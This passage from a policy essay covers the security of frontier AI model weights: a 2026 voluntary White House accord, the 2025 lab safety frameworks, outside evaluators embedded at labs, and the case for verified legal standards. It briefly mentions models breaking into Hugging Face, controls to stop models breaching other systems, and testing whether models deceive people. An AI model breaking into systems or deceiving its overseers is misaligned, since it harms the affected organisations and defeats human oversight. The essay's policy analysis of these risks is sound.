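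In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the Trump White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories announced no means of enforcement. The controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and to stop models from breaking into other systems. Duball mentions no commitment on the theft of weights, which the 2023 promise explicitly covered.

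Companies have made more specific promises in their own safety frameworks. These are the terms in three versions from 2025:

| Framework | Capability that triggers protection | Protection for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training | Against most non-state attackers, excluding sophisticated insiders |
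| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" ability in any of these | No further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | About RAND's SL2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Greatly speeding up AI research | About SL3 |
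| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automating AI research | About SL4 |

Google DeepMind's choice of RAND's SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks looks too low. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal gangs or insiders, and a gang could immediately use a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic set a higher target for weapons. OpenAI's promise is hard to compare with either because the company describes types of security controls without tying them to a RAND level.

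In May 2025, shortly before putting its stronger protections into effect, Anthropic narrowed them to exclude employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. It then introduced the egress limits and two-party authorisation that it had previously only planned. In February 2026, with version 3 of its policy, Anthropic stopped promising to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that one company can't reach the highest levels alone, and separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

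OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to do less. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations and argues that these levels will reduce risk much less if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

### Who has tested these claims

Large developers already hold general security certificates, for which outside auditors review matters such as passwords, staff access and incident plans. These audits can find careless mistakes, but confirming that a company follows its procedures doesn't test whether someone could steal its models. OpenAI's framework lists regular outside audits as a possible security control. No outside group seems to have published the results of an attempt to steal a leading developer's weights.

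Two new arrangements give outsiders much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

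Neither arrangement seems to cover weight security directly. METR and Apollo are known for testing what models can do and whether they deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models behave and work internally. An examiner with employee-like access might notice that too many people can access the weights, but would need different skills and explicit permission to test whether an intruder could steal them.

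Incidents have therefore revealed more than audits. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee found a weakness that no published audit had mentioned. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns about model cybersecurity that its staff had raised months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Neither case involved a known theft of weights, but both are reasons to be cautious about a company's own account of its security.

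### Whether to require verified standards

The main argument for a legal minimum is that a theft could harm outsiders, and developers have little reason to take that harm into account. Customers can't push for better protection because they can't see how well a company guards its weights. Competition weakens the incentive further, and all three companies in the table have made some of their strongest protections conditional, in one way or another, on what the rest of the industry does. A common rule would address this by holding the companies it covered to the same minimum, but it would not bind foreign competitors outside its jurisdiction.

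A rule requiring companies to protect model weights would achieve much less without verification. Theft can go unnoticed, so even an honest company can wrongly believe that its defenses work.

Opponents can argue that strict limits on access slow research, and section 1513 itself requires the Pentagon to take that delay into account. The department suspended outside CMMC assessments partly because of the burden on small businesses. That burden is a good reason to exempt a 20-person supplier, but a weak reason to exempt the few companies that train frontier models and have billions in revenue.

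A more difficult objection is that audits could compromise secrecy. A detailed audit of a weight store would help a thief plan an attack, and every examiner with deep access is one more insider whom a foreign state could recruit. Examiners could reduce the risk of helping a thief by working on the developer's premises and publishing only the security level reached, the date and any serious failures. A foreign state could still recruit them, so they would need the same vetting and restrictions as the developer's own staff.

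Fixed rules also become outdated. A law that copied RAND's 2024 list of SL3 measures might force companies to maintain old defenses that attackers with newer AI tools could bypass. Vought similarly complained about putting paperwork ahead of security. Legislators could instead specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop and require regular break-in tests with current tools.

This would work reasonably well up to SL3. Outside estimates already put the leading companies near that level, so the requirement would be demanding but reasonable. Private testers can't imitate an attack by a major state, so the NSA would be a more realistic examiner for SL4 and SL5. But even its staff would have no research company operating at SL5 to use as a comparison.
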